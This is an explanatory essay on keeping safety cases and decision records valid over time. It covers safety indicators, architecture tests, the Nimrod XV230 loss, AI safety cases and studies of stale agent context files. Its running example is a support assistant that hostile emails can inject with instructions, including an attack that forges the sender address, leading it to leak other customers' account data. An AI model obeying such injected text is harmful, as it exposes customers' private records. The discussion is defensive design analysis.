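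Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, illustrate an indicator with invented numbers. An aircraft steers itself along a runway's painted centre line using a camera and a neural network. If the network loses track of the line, a safeguard should disengage it. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75 per cent. Denney and Pai set a limit of two failures in ten taxi runs.

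After the aircraft enters service, its operators want to get more use out of the runway, so they let the network stay in control for longer before the safeguard steps in. The safeguard then fails four times in ten runs, which is over the limit. Adding these runs to the tests gives a new estimate of how often it works:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71 per cent

Denney and Pai put this into a model of the whole system. The estimated chance of the aircraft running off the side of the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Both figures fall into the same "low" risk category, so a manager who saw only the category would not see the change. When the operators then also relax the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original figure. All of this can happen before any aircraft leaves the runway. Denney and Pai call this "practical drift", in which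 people loosen safeguards for good operational reasons and take the lack of accidents as a sign that they are still safe.

The example also shows how hard it is to choose a limit. Even if the safeguard still worked as well as it did in the tests, it would have a 47 per cent chance of failing at least three times in ten runs and setting off the alarm. Setting the alarm to go off only after more than four failures would reduce this chance to 8 per cent, but the alarm would not have gone off in Denney and Pai's example. Ten runs are too few to tell a safeguard that works 75 per cent of the time from one that has become noticeably worse.

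### Proposals for AI systems

*Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (Cârlan, 2023) presents a commercial tool that maintains "live" safety cases for self-driving vehicles. In December 2024, Cârlan and co-authors proposed a similar system for frontier AI, summarised by Lee and colleagues, that revises safety cases semi-automatically. Its two main parts are checkable safety arguments, which connect the claims to the current state of the AI system, and safety performance indicators, which connect the claims to live measurements. The 2021 review describes an earlier form of checkable safety arguments, which compares a safety case with engineers' models of the product. It was one of the few methods that could trace the effects of a change through an argument without raising false alarms.

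Cârlan and co-authors demonstrated the system on a template for safety cases about cyberattacks. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot carry out a serious attack. With invented numbers, the two parts might fit together like this:

1. The developer links the claim to a particular version of the model, the tools it can use, and its test results. It adds an indicator, which is the share of a set of hacking tasks that the model can solve, with a limit of 20 per cent.
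2. If the company gives the model a new tool, the argument no longer matches the system. The check fails and points to the claim.
3. If the system stays the same but testers find a better way to prompt the model, its score might rise to 25 per cent. The indicator passes its limit, and the claim counts as false.
4. In either case, the software marks the other claims that depend on this one.
5. People at the company decide whether to run more tests, restrict the model or withdraw the claim.

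The developer can take the first step only if the safety case defines the system. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not make clear whether it covered the model's tools, so software could not have determined whether a new tool affected the case. The fifth step is also harder than it looks, because the alert may arrive when the company is about to release the model. A demonstration on a template can show that the parts work together, but not how a company would respond to an alert.

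Lee and colleagues' own contribution includes a "continuous-evolution pattern", published in January 2026, which is a reusable outline for arguing that an AI system remains acceptably safe after an update. The developer has to show that:

- it followed a formal procedure for changes, with a way to undo them
- the new version is not significantly worse than the old one, or than some alternative system, on safety tests
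- the safety performance indicators are within limits set in advance
- somebody has checked and approved the revised safety case, and left a record of doing so.

The second condition can let a worse version pass. Suppose the old version of the support assistant obeyed 2 of 200 hostile test emails and the new one obeys 6. The rate has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant because there are so few failures, so the update would pass. Several updates in a row could pass this way unless the team compares each one with the last version it fully reviewed. It would be better to decide beforehand how much worse a new version may be and require evidence that it stays within that margin, as Lee and colleagues do elsewhere in the same paper.

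The paper's case study tests that other approach. GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers in a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviewers' decisions were inconsistent in 2.8 per cent of cases with the AI and 3.0 per cent without it, a difference of less than half a tender. The trial compared two ways of working at one point in time, so it provides no evidence on whether the continuous-evolution pattern would keep a safety case sound through a series of updates.

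Software can also rewrite the argument itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold and stops if it passes a higher one. A program called PRISM uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate the probability of various outcomes. Whenever engineers change a requirement or PRISM produces a new result, a plugin regenerates the matching part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to link the results of a second checking program to the argument by hand.

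Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest that each claim could have a confidence score once the robot is in service. A claim whose score fell below, say, 0.95 would be marked "reopened". Engineers would then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and prioritise them by their importance to safety and the cost of new evidence, as estimated at the design stage. But Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-stage part, and their example is illustrative.

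Regenerating an argument keeps it consistent with the latest results, even if they are worse than the old ones. If the robot's chance of finishing a patrol safely fell from 99 to 96 per cent, the new document could simply state the lower figure. The engineers therefore need to decide beforehand what figure would be too low.

In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), Dykstra suggests judging arrangements like these by their "invalidation latency", which is roughly how long an assumption can be false before the system stops relying on it. For ADR 12, the first assumption failed at month 3, so a yearly expiry date would have meant a latency of nine months.

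### Automated tests of the architecture

Ordinary software teams have a simpler way to reduce this delay. Most run automated tests whenever a developer changes the code, and a failed test can block the change. These tests usually check that features work, but some teams also test properties of the overall design, such as "the payment system never calls the marketing system" or "every page loads within two seconds". Software architects often call this second kind of test a fitness function, after the functions in evolutionary computing that score how well a candidate solution meets a goal.

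The support team could have written one for ADR 12:

```python
def test_assistant_reads_only_help_pages():
    sources = connected_sources(assistant)
    assert sources == {"help_pages"}, "Reopen ADR 12"
```

In month 3, a developer connects the mailbox and runs the tests. This test fails before any customer's email reaches the assistant, and the error message names the record to reopen, so the developer doesn't need to have heard of ADR 12. A developer could still get past the test by adding the mailbox to the permitted list, so the team should require the record owner's approval for changes to the test.

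Companies that run machine-learning models can apply the same idea to an entire release. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes systems that turn legal, ethical and safety requirements into rules that software can check. The release system can automatically block a new model if the model misses a safety threshold or the company cannot show where it came from.

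A fitness function checks only what the team can express as a test, usually before release. The one above would still pass if somebody gave a supplier permission to edit the help pages, because the assistant would still be reading only help pages. No test of the code could have shown that support staff had stopped opening emails. The team needs measurements from the product in use to detect that.

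### An indicator for the support assistant

Suppose that at month 9 the team had let the support assistant send replies only after restricting its lookups to the account of the customer who wrote in. The decision to allow sending depends on this restriction, so the team attaches an indicator to it.

| Part | For the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant does not give one customer's data to another |
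| Measurement | The number of replies for which the assistant opened an account other than the sender's, taken from the account database's own log |
| Limit | Zero |
| Automatic response | The assistant stops sending, and its replies go to staff as drafts |
| Who decides what happens next | The security lead, who finds the cause and either restores the restriction or writes a new record |

Five months later, couples who share an order complain that the assistant can't find it when the partner who didn't place it writes in. A developer fixes this by removing the restriction. The replies are now more helpful and pass every quality test.

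Suppose five innocent emails a week lead the assistant to open somebody else's account. The first should arrive within a day or two, pushing the indicator past its limit, and the assistant then stops sending. At the earlier estimate of two successful thefts a month, each costing $10,000, the expected loss by then is a little under $1,000. If the team had counted only confirmed leaks, it would have waited about two weeks on average for the first theft, and then for the victim to find out and complain. The leading indicator is faster because harmless exceptions to the restriction are more common than attacks and reveal the same fault.

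The same measurement would be nearly useless if the team had never restricted the lookup. Five innocent exceptions a week would then be normal, so a limit of zero would set off an alarm almost every week. If the team raised the limit to ten a week and there were two thefts a month, the alarm would take more than nine months on average to go off, and even then the cause might be an unusual number of couples.

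A fitness function that checked that one customer could not open another's account would have caught the developer's change before release. The indicator is still worth having because the restriction could fail in ways the test does not cover. For example, a database error could merge two customers' accounts for a few hours, or a new feature could access the records by another route.

### What measurement misses

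The indicator has a serious flaw. It compares the account the assistant opened with the address in the email's "from" line, which an attacker may be able to forge. An attacker who forged a victim's address could ask for the reply to go somewhere else. The assistant would open the victim's account, as the claim allows, and send the data to the attacker, and the indicator would still read zero.

The team had assumed that whoever writes from an address owns it, but never wrote this down. It therefore didn't measure whether the assumption held, and the measurement it did have relied on the assumption being true. Meta's support bot had a similar weakness when it reset Instagram passwords without verifying email addresses.

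Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can show that a claim is false when its reading goes beyond the limit, but a reading within the limit does not prove the claim. They also list eleven ways the whole method could fail. For example, a large safety case has too many claims to measure them all, a leading indicator may warn too late, and the engineers may not find the cause in time. They propose monitoring the indicators themselves, with an alarm for any loss that occurs while all the detailed indicators are within their limits. If a customer complained about a leak while the assistant's indicator read zero, the team would know it was measuring the wrong thing. But this alarm is a lagging indicator, so it goes off only after somebody has been harmed.

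Counting incidents is not enough to monitor very rare harms, because too few occur. Denney and Pai's aircraft is supposed to run off the side of a runway no more than once in a million taxi runs. To be 95 per cent confident of this from counting alone, the operators would need about three million runs without such an accident. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is one mass-casualty event in ten million years, so the same test would take about 30 million years.

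Denney and Pai instead count safeguard failures, which happen often enough to measure, and calculate how much these change the risk of an accident. They acknowledge that people may doubt any numbers for events as rare as accidents, and think it helps to report the change in risk relative to the approved level. But the calculation depends on a model of how safeguard failures lead to accidents. If the model leaves out a route to an accident, the indicators will probably miss it too.

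### Proposals and practice

Aviation has long used safety performance indicators to manage safety in general, but there is much less experience of connecting them to the claims of a safety case. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025), which applies the idea to robots that work alongside people, notes that practical applications "remain scarce". These robots are a promising place to start, since many already limit their speed and force, which engineers can measure. At least one company, the maker of nLoop, thought it could sell live safety cases to makers of self-driving vehicles, but a product description is not evidence that live safety cases prevent accidents.

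Nirujan and colleagues found a similar pattern among 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and fairness into practice when they run machine-learning models. Many proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one in realistic production conditions or over a long period. The mechanisms tended to cover separate parts of the work and rarely connected what a monitor detected to the person responsible for acting on it. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

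For a small team, the case for automated architecture tests is stronger than the case for continuously monitoring a whole safety argument, even without a trial of the tests. A test like the one for ADR 12 takes a few minutes to write, and its failure is hard to miss. Continuous monitoring takes much more work, and none of the proposals for AI systems described here includes a comparison of developers who use it with developers who don't.

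## The doubt that safety documents keep a system safe

Expiry dates, review triggers and safety performance indicators help a team keep its safety documents consistent with its product. But some safety researchers think that people who have to argue that a product is safe will nearly always manage to, and that they would do more good by spending the time on the product.

### The objection to arguing for safety

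Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people thought safety cases would prevent another. In *NYTimes*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) recalls reading everything she could find on the subject and then writing a paper against the idea, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011).

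Leveson's first objection to safety cases is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a conclusion and neglecting evidence against it. A company that has to show its system is safe starts with that conclusion, so its engineers collect the tests that went well and may not look hard for one that would go badly. The regulator reads the argument in the order the company chose, and can slip into the company's way of thinking instead of trying to prove it wrong. Leveson also doubted that the US government would ever pay for enough regulators who could judge whatever argument a company came up with. She wrote that some of the American companies that promoted safety cases hoped to escape the strict procedures they already had to follow.

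In *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson proposes that engineers ask how a system could cause harm and then build limits that prevent it. She contrasts this with the older aim of making each part more reliable, which is not enough because a system can cause an accident even when every part does what its designer intended. In her method, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), engineers ask of each action the system can take whether it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The design must then enforce a limit for each danger they find.

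The safety researchers Andrew Rae and David Provan make a distinction that helps explain the critics' worry. "Safety work" is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as writing assessments and holding reviews. The "safety of work" is how well the organisation prevents harm when people do the job. An organisation can do more safety work without preventing any more harm. If the support team renewed ADR 12 every quarter without looking at the assistant, that would be safety work, but it would not make customers' data any safer. It might even make the data less safe by reassuring everyone. Rae had written about this earlier with Alexander in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017).

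### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws from three different decades. A column for SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, explains how the first and third worked:

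1. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another, so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. The duct passed through the bottom of a bay full of fuel pipes, where leaking fuel could collect.
2. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that took its air from the same duct. Crews now used the duct throughout a flight.
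3. In 1982 the RAF needed Nimrods to refuel in the air for the Falklands War, and in about 1989 British Aerospace made the equipment permanent. The tanks had valves that let out excess fuel. On the ground, this fuel fell on the tarmac. In the air, it blew along the side of the aircraft, and some of it got back in through gaps between the panels.

This is much the same pattern as the support assistant's, but over 20 years instead of nine months. Neither later change altered the part that it made dangerous. The valve and duct on XV230 probably both worked as their designers intended. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide from the UK's military flying regulator, says it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed, which makes the case a very good example of Leveson's point.

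The RAF also had plenty of warning about leaks. According to SPE, leaks rose from 0.5 per thousand flying hours in 1980 to 3.5 in 2000, but nobody analysed the trend. Most leaks did no harm, so people came to see them as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have served as a warning.

By then a safety case for the Nimrod was nearly complete. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for every military aircraft, including those that had been flying for decades. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team did the third. The Military Aviation Authority lists their mistakes about the bay where the fire started.

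| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such system |
| Crews used the hot duct only to start engines | Crews used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking about 30 times a year as early as 1988 |

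The last claim may once have been reasonable. The Nimrod had more than 400 couplings. If the writers meant that each would leak once in a million hours, the whole aircraft would have had about 0.4 leaks per thousand hours, which is close to the real rate for 1980. By 2000 the real rate was about nine times higher.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", including the fire risk from the duct, and did not tell its customer how many there were. The project team later rated that fire risk "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case was therefore only a matter of writing down what everybody knew.

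For most of those thirty years the aircraft leaked less, and for the first 13 it did not refuel in the air at all. The Ariane 5 engineers made a similar mistake with far less experience to go on. Safety standards can also encourage this mistake. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another thread on the same mailing list, complains that an international standard lets companies reuse software that is "proven in use", and that its requirements for doing so are weak.

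The Nimrod safety case shows that a rule requiring review is not always enough. It was a forced reopening, meaning a review of past decisions that a rule requires whether or not anyone asks for it. It took four years, cost £400,000, and covered the aircraft and bay involved in the later accident. It failed because the people who did it already believed the aircraft was safe.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

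In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. But he thought that the armed forces' version had led to "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices. At RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, hardly anyone knew that the Nimrod safety case existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

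He recommended that each type of aircraft have one short "risk case" for its whole life, backed by a single list of risks. The new name was meant to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. The ministry would stop paying contractors to write these documents. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major part in them, including mechanics, who could have corrected most of the table above from memory.

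He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly that, for old aircraft, reconstructing the safety case somebody should have written at the time does more harm than good. It is better to start with how people use the aircraft now and look for hazards. A software team with a five-year-old decision record could likewise start with what the product does now, even if it never finds out what the record's author was thinking.

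The ministry took only part of this advice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The Military Aviation Authority still requires safety cases and defines them as arguments that a system is safe. Its audits later found that people did not properly understand how to develop or use them, and that all too often the cases were just a place to store evidence.

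### In defence of safety cases

Richard Hawkins, of the University of York, accepts most of the criticism but blames the way people make safety cases. His *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been "prepared with proper skill, care and attention". Hawkins proposes that engineers pause each time they add a layer to the argument and look for challenges to it. One kind, a rebuttal, is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report of a fuel leak when the claim is that leaks do not happen. Another, an undercutting challenge, shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, an argument that fire is unlikely because the duct is rarely hot is undercut by the discovery that crews use the duct throughout the flight.

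The method should help people who want to find problems, but it is less clear whether it would help people like the Nimrod team, who could have written "no challenges found" at every step. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

A second defence is that other kinds of regulation have the same weakness. Leveson thinks a company that must follow a fixed process avoids confirmation bias because it cannot choose what to show the regulator. Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied in the thread that companies select their facts under any regime, and that beautiful paperwork about a test may reveal little about the product. In February 2014, Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University,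 asked in the *NYTimes* thread why, if the bias was such a problem, civil aviation's approved company engineers did not suffer from it "in spades". Eight months earlier, a Boeing employee in a similar role had approved the plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function. Ladkin's example was therefore a poor one, but it supports his wider point, because Boeing was working under detailed rules rather than a safety case regime.

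I think the best defence of safety documents is that an argument is easier to attack once it is written down. The Nimrod team's belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" was too vague to refute, but anyone could have checked the claim that the bay had a fire suppression system by inspecting the bay. Writing the argument down only helps if the document reaches someone able and willing to check it. Kelly, as summarised by the Military Aviation Authority, warned that organisations train people to write safety cases but often forget to train people to challenge them.

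### Whether safety cases reduce harm

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases keep a system safe. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", a judgment that carries some weight because all three work at York, where researchers developed much of the method. The main study of whether safety cases work relied on published literature and interviews about people's own experience. Reports of successful projects are little more than detailed anecdotes. Companies keep most safety cases confidential, and researchers have no control groups. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence, and that it is useful to compare safety cases with whatever else the money could buy.

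Both sides have used the offshore oil industry as evidence. In 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and killed 167 people. Britain then required offshore operators to write safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, observes that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have since stopped. But Leveson's 2011 paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, points to offshore oil as an industry that adopted safety cases and had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson's review of the paper, which has the same title, calls this a "bold statement".

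Neither comparison tells us much. Suppose that the North Sea used to have a major accident every ten years on average. (The figure is invented.) The chance of a 29-year gap, from the new regulations in 1992 to Zotov's paper, would then be

*e*^(−29/10) ≈ 5.5 per cent

so luck would be an unlikely explanation. But a disaster on that scale probably changed many things about how oil companies behaved, and the calculation cannot separate safety cases from the rest. Leveson's comparison has the opposite problem, because governments tend to demand safety cases from industries that are already dangerous.

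In 2014 Leveson herself warned against using safety records to judge whether safety cases work. Someone had suggested that Britain's good record on workplace safety might be due to safety cases, and she replied that the record was at least a century older than they were. She then said that SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, had an incredible record without them. That example shows that an organisation can be very safe without a safety case, but not that the Navy would have done worse with one.

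For a small team, the lack of evidence that safety documents keep a system safe is a reason to spend little time and money on them. A ten-minute record can be worth writing on the chance that it helps, but it is much harder to justify spending four years and £400,000 on that chance.

### AI safety cases and the people who rely on them

Feakins and colleagues think that AI companies risk repeating the mistakes made with the Nimrod. In most proposals for AI safety cases, the developer trains a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no dangerous abilities. Aircraft engineers test their engines against bird strikes, but they also base their safety argument on all the design decisions they made to reduce the chance of harm. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training, while its findings could still change the model.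 For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could alter the training to limit what the model can do with them.

Leveson could agree with nearly all of that, since she too complains that safety efforts start too late. The remaining disagreement is whether presenting the result as an argument helps. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

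AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this precedent no longer supports the researchers if they leave out the methods those industries use. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the methods worked in those industries. Ibrahim Habli, one of the paper's three authors, also co-wrote the 2021 paper that called the evidence for that assumption poor.

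A newer worry is that a safety case may no longer show that anybody understands the system. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on understanding in AI safety decisions, point out that engineers used to have to understand a system to write a good safety case for it. Now an AI model can write a coherent one in minutes, and managers under pressure to release may not examine it closely. The problem is not entirely new, since the Nimrod's advisers signed off reports they had not read, but AI has made such reports much easier to produce.

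Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever makes the decision should also write a personal statement justifying the claim that they understand the decision well enough. The statement covers the decision, how the decision-maker framed it, the system in its setting and the safety argument. The decision-maker must be able to explain each of these, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and state whether it matters. A manager who had to predict what would happen if fuel leaked onto the Nimrod's duct might have checked whether there was a fire extinguisher.

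They also ask decision-makers to list the simplifications in an argument and to check that each is "true enough" for the decision. The team made one in ADR 12 when it wrote that outsiders could not add text to the help pages, although it estimated that a hostile text would get in once every 100 months. That was true enough when the worst result was a wrong answer on a staff member's screen, but it would not have been for an assistant that could leak customers' records.

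Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Checking their own understanding led them to change the safety argument, the system and the decision. This is encouraging, but they never gave the tests of understanding to a real decision-maker. The statement is also one more document that an AI model could write.

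### A limit in the design

Leveson's approach would lead an engineer to limit the support assistant, as already suggested, to the account of the customer who wrote in. An instruction to the model would not be enough, because a prompt injection might override it. The account database could instead enforce the limit by issuing a new key for each email. Once the company had verified the sender's address, the key would open only that customer's account, and it would expire when the reply was sent.

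Using the earlier invented figures, two of the 20 hostile emails each month would still fool the model. But each would now waste about $50 of staff time instead of causing a $10,000 leak, so the expected loss would fall from $20,000 a month to $100. Even if the model obeyed all 20, the loss would be

20 × $50 = $1,000

which is the most that the team will tolerate. The team would no longer need to know how well the model resists prompt injection, and the limit would work even if nobody ever read ADR 12 again.

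It would work only while it stayed in place, though. Suppose the company starts selling to businesses a year later. Office managers want to ask about orders that their colleagues placed, so a developer changes the key to open every account with the same email domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The change works well in a test with three business customers. But the assistant now treats everyone with a Gmail address as colleagues, so anyone can open a free Gmail account and ask about the orders of every other customer who has one.

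The Nimrod lost a physical safeguard in a similar way. As long as it refuelled on the ground, gravity carried any excess fuel away from the aircraft. That protection disappeared when the RAF began to refuel the Nimrod in the air, without anyone having to decide to remove it.

A later feature can undo a safety limit built into the design, just as it can undo any other early safety decision. The limit protects even people who don't know about it, but it still needs a written explanation, because an access key with unexplained narrow permissions looks much like an oversight.

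## Whether written decisions go stale, and whether software can find them

Ariane 5, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX show that a written decision can stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. But people investigated these cases because they ended in disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary software. A small team can sensibly leave its old records alone if the problem is rare, but if it is common, the team probably needs software to help find outdated decisions, because nobody has time to keep rereading everything.

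Several 2026 studies counted stale records or tested tools that might find them. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers compared the records with.

### Searching for premises

When a team reverses a decision, it should review any later decisions that relied on the old one. Sandulu and colleagues tested whether a language model could find these dependencies. They collected 1,060 decision records from 36 open-source repositories and chose 60 for the test. Two AI annotators agreed on an answer key of 61 premises, including 16 that the later record never mentions.

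The researchers then hid the reference numbers in each of the 60 records and gave each record to a model with a list of up to 40 earlier records. The model had to pick out the record's premises from the list.

The models' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's picks that are correct) and recall (the share of the real premises that it picks).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

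A model needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it picked every record on every list, its recall would be perfect, but only about 4 per cent of its picks would be correct, so its F1 would be about 0.08.

The best of the models that the researchers had planned to test, Qwen3.8-27B, had a precision of 0.683 and a recall of 0.847, so

F1 = 2 × 0.683 × 0.847 / (0.683 + 0.847) ≈ 0.756

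A simple program that looked for words from the earlier record's title in the later record scored 0.466. It found none of the 11 premises whose titles had little in common with the later record, while Qwen found about eight. Two models that the researchers added afterwards scored about 0.80, but their lead over Qwen could be due to chance.

A team could run a model like this whenever it supersedes a record. Roughly a third of Qwen's suggestions were wrong, usually because two records dealt with the same topic without one depending on the other. A developer could dismiss most of those quickly. Missed premises are a bigger worry, because Qwen missed a third of the 16 premises that the later record never mentioned. When it reasoned before answering, it missed about one of the 16 but made more wrong suggestions. With so few cases, the improvement could be luck. Both annotators were Claude models,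 so the answer key may also miss some premises.

### Few stale records turned up

Sandulu and colleagues also looked for records that had actually gone stale. Of the 1,060 records, 66 had been superseded. A later record that depended on one of those 66 might still be marked "accepted" if nobody had reviewed it, even though the decision it relied on had been replaced. The researchers found only two or three such records, far below the threshold they had set beforehand of 20 in three repositories. In a project called Meadow, for example, an accepted record uses storage keys in a format that a later record replaced.

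The 66 reversals produced only three outdated decisions, which is good evidence that reversing a decision does not usually make many others outdated. Perhaps teams update related decisions as they go, or perhaps most decisions have few others depending on them.

The search was incomplete, though. The researchers looked for unmentioned dependencies in only 30 of the 66 cases. This probably matters little, since at the same rate a search of all 66 would have found perhaps five stale records. They also searched only records written before the replacement. They would have missed any later record whose author relied on the old decision without knowing that the team had dropped it, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

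A more serious limitation is that the search began with superseded records, so in each case somebody had already noticed a change and written it down. The search could not have found ADR 12, the support assistant's record. Its acceptance failed at month 9 because of what the assistant could do by then, but nobody had superseded any record. The researchers would have had to compare ADR 12 with the running product, and they compared records only with other records.

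The same problem may affect many of the other 994 records or almost none of them. It is hard even to tell which records are meant to be in force, because the researchers' program could not read a status for 283 of the 1,060.

### Context files that fall behind the code

Agent context files are easier to compare with the product, because they often name files and folders that a program can look up. Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, examined 452 of the most popular repositories on GitHub on 18 October 2026. Of these, 220 had at least one context file in a standard place. The median file had last changed 48 days earlier, and its repository had received 229 commits since then. (A commit is a saved set of changes.)

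Those 229 commits might not have touched anything the file describes, so Gholinejad checked the paths that the files named. In the median file that named any, 22 per cent of them led to nothing in the repository. Many of these were probably not mistakes. Some were folders that appear only when a developer builds the software, and others were bare file names for files that might be deeper in the project. Excluding such cases lowered the figure to 9.5 per cent.

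Context files that had gone unchanged through more commits did not have more broken paths, which is evidence against steady decay. The correlation was slightly negative across files (−0.15) and close to zero across repositories (0.03). This result is more credible because Gholinejad also offers a tool for keeping project knowledge current and might have preferred a different one.

One possible explanation is that many of the paths were wrong from the start. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 paths in 3,602 context files, and their program could not find 5.3 per cent of the paths. They examined 180 of the missing paths by hand and judged 42 per cent to be real errors, which implies that about 2.2 per cent of all the paths were wrong. The rate for READMEs, the introductory files that projects write for people, was similar at 3.5 per cent.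 Slightly more than half of the errors in context files had been there since somebody wrote the line. Some paths named folders that a team had planned but never built, and a few looked invented.

The difference between 22 and 2.2 per cent probably comes mostly from method. Ghimire and Damian accepted a path if it matched the end of a longer one, and they corrected for false alarms. They also studied less famous projects. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) shows how much the choice of statistic matters. Treude and Baltes found outdated references to code in 23 per cent of 356 repositories, but these made up only 230 of 18,048 references, or 1.3 per cent. When one of the two researchers checked 50 of the 230 by hand, 32 were actually outdated.

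Ghimire and Damian also followed 44,732 initially correct paths for a median of 1.7 months. In that time 2.6 per cent went stale. Developers or their agents corrected 61 per cent of the stale paths, mostly in the same commit that moved the code. The rest were still wrong when the study ended, typically about two months after the code had changed. Paths that nobody fixed immediately tended to stay wrong, as one would expect from neglect. A scheduled review might catch them.

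Paths are an easy test, however, because a developer who moves a folder can search for its old name and update every mention. When the support staff changed their habits, nobody had an old name to search for that would have led them to "staff read the email itself" in ADR 7.

### Rules that were never true

Some context files also have rules about which parts of a program may use which, such as "never import from the server folder in the client folder". These are closer to safety decisions, because they forbid something. Ghimire and Damian found 184 such rules that they could check. Only four held at first and failed later, but 33 (18 per cent) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of those were still broken at the end.

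In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first context file. One file had a rule that agents should not use a certain library in business code, which already used it in 107 places. The teams seem to have been writing down the design they wanted, often midway through a long migration. A few files included a note about this, but most gave no sign that the existing code did not yet follow the rule.

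A safety record can also be wrong from the day it is written. Suppose the support assistant's context file says "the assistant opens only the sender's account" because a developer intends to build that limit next month. Another team reads the line and accepts the risk of letting the assistant send replies, relying on a safeguard that doesn't exist. Checking for changes since the line was written would not reveal the mistake, so somebody has to check the line against the code on the day it is added.

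### Whether outdated files mislead agents

A stale context file matters less if agents get little from it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help four coding agents. The agents attempted 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files. Each agent tried every task with no context file and with an AI-written one, and tried the 138 tasks with the developers' own file as well.

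Context files did not significantly change how many tasks the agents solved. AI-written files raised the cost by 20 to 23 per cent. Developer-written files did significantly better than AI-written ones, but their small advantage over having no file could be due to chance.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, repeated the comparison with two newer agents and 288 runs, and also found no measurable effect. In the near misses, the agents usually lacked skill rather than information about the project. But the test was too small to provide much evidence, since it had only a 57 per cent chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

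An outdated context file could still do harm. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the code passed its tests, and they noted that security might be different. They also found that agents followed the files' instructions, so an outdated instruction can do a lot of damage. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, and otherwise they almost never did. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents find the right files any sooner, so an outdated description may do little damage.

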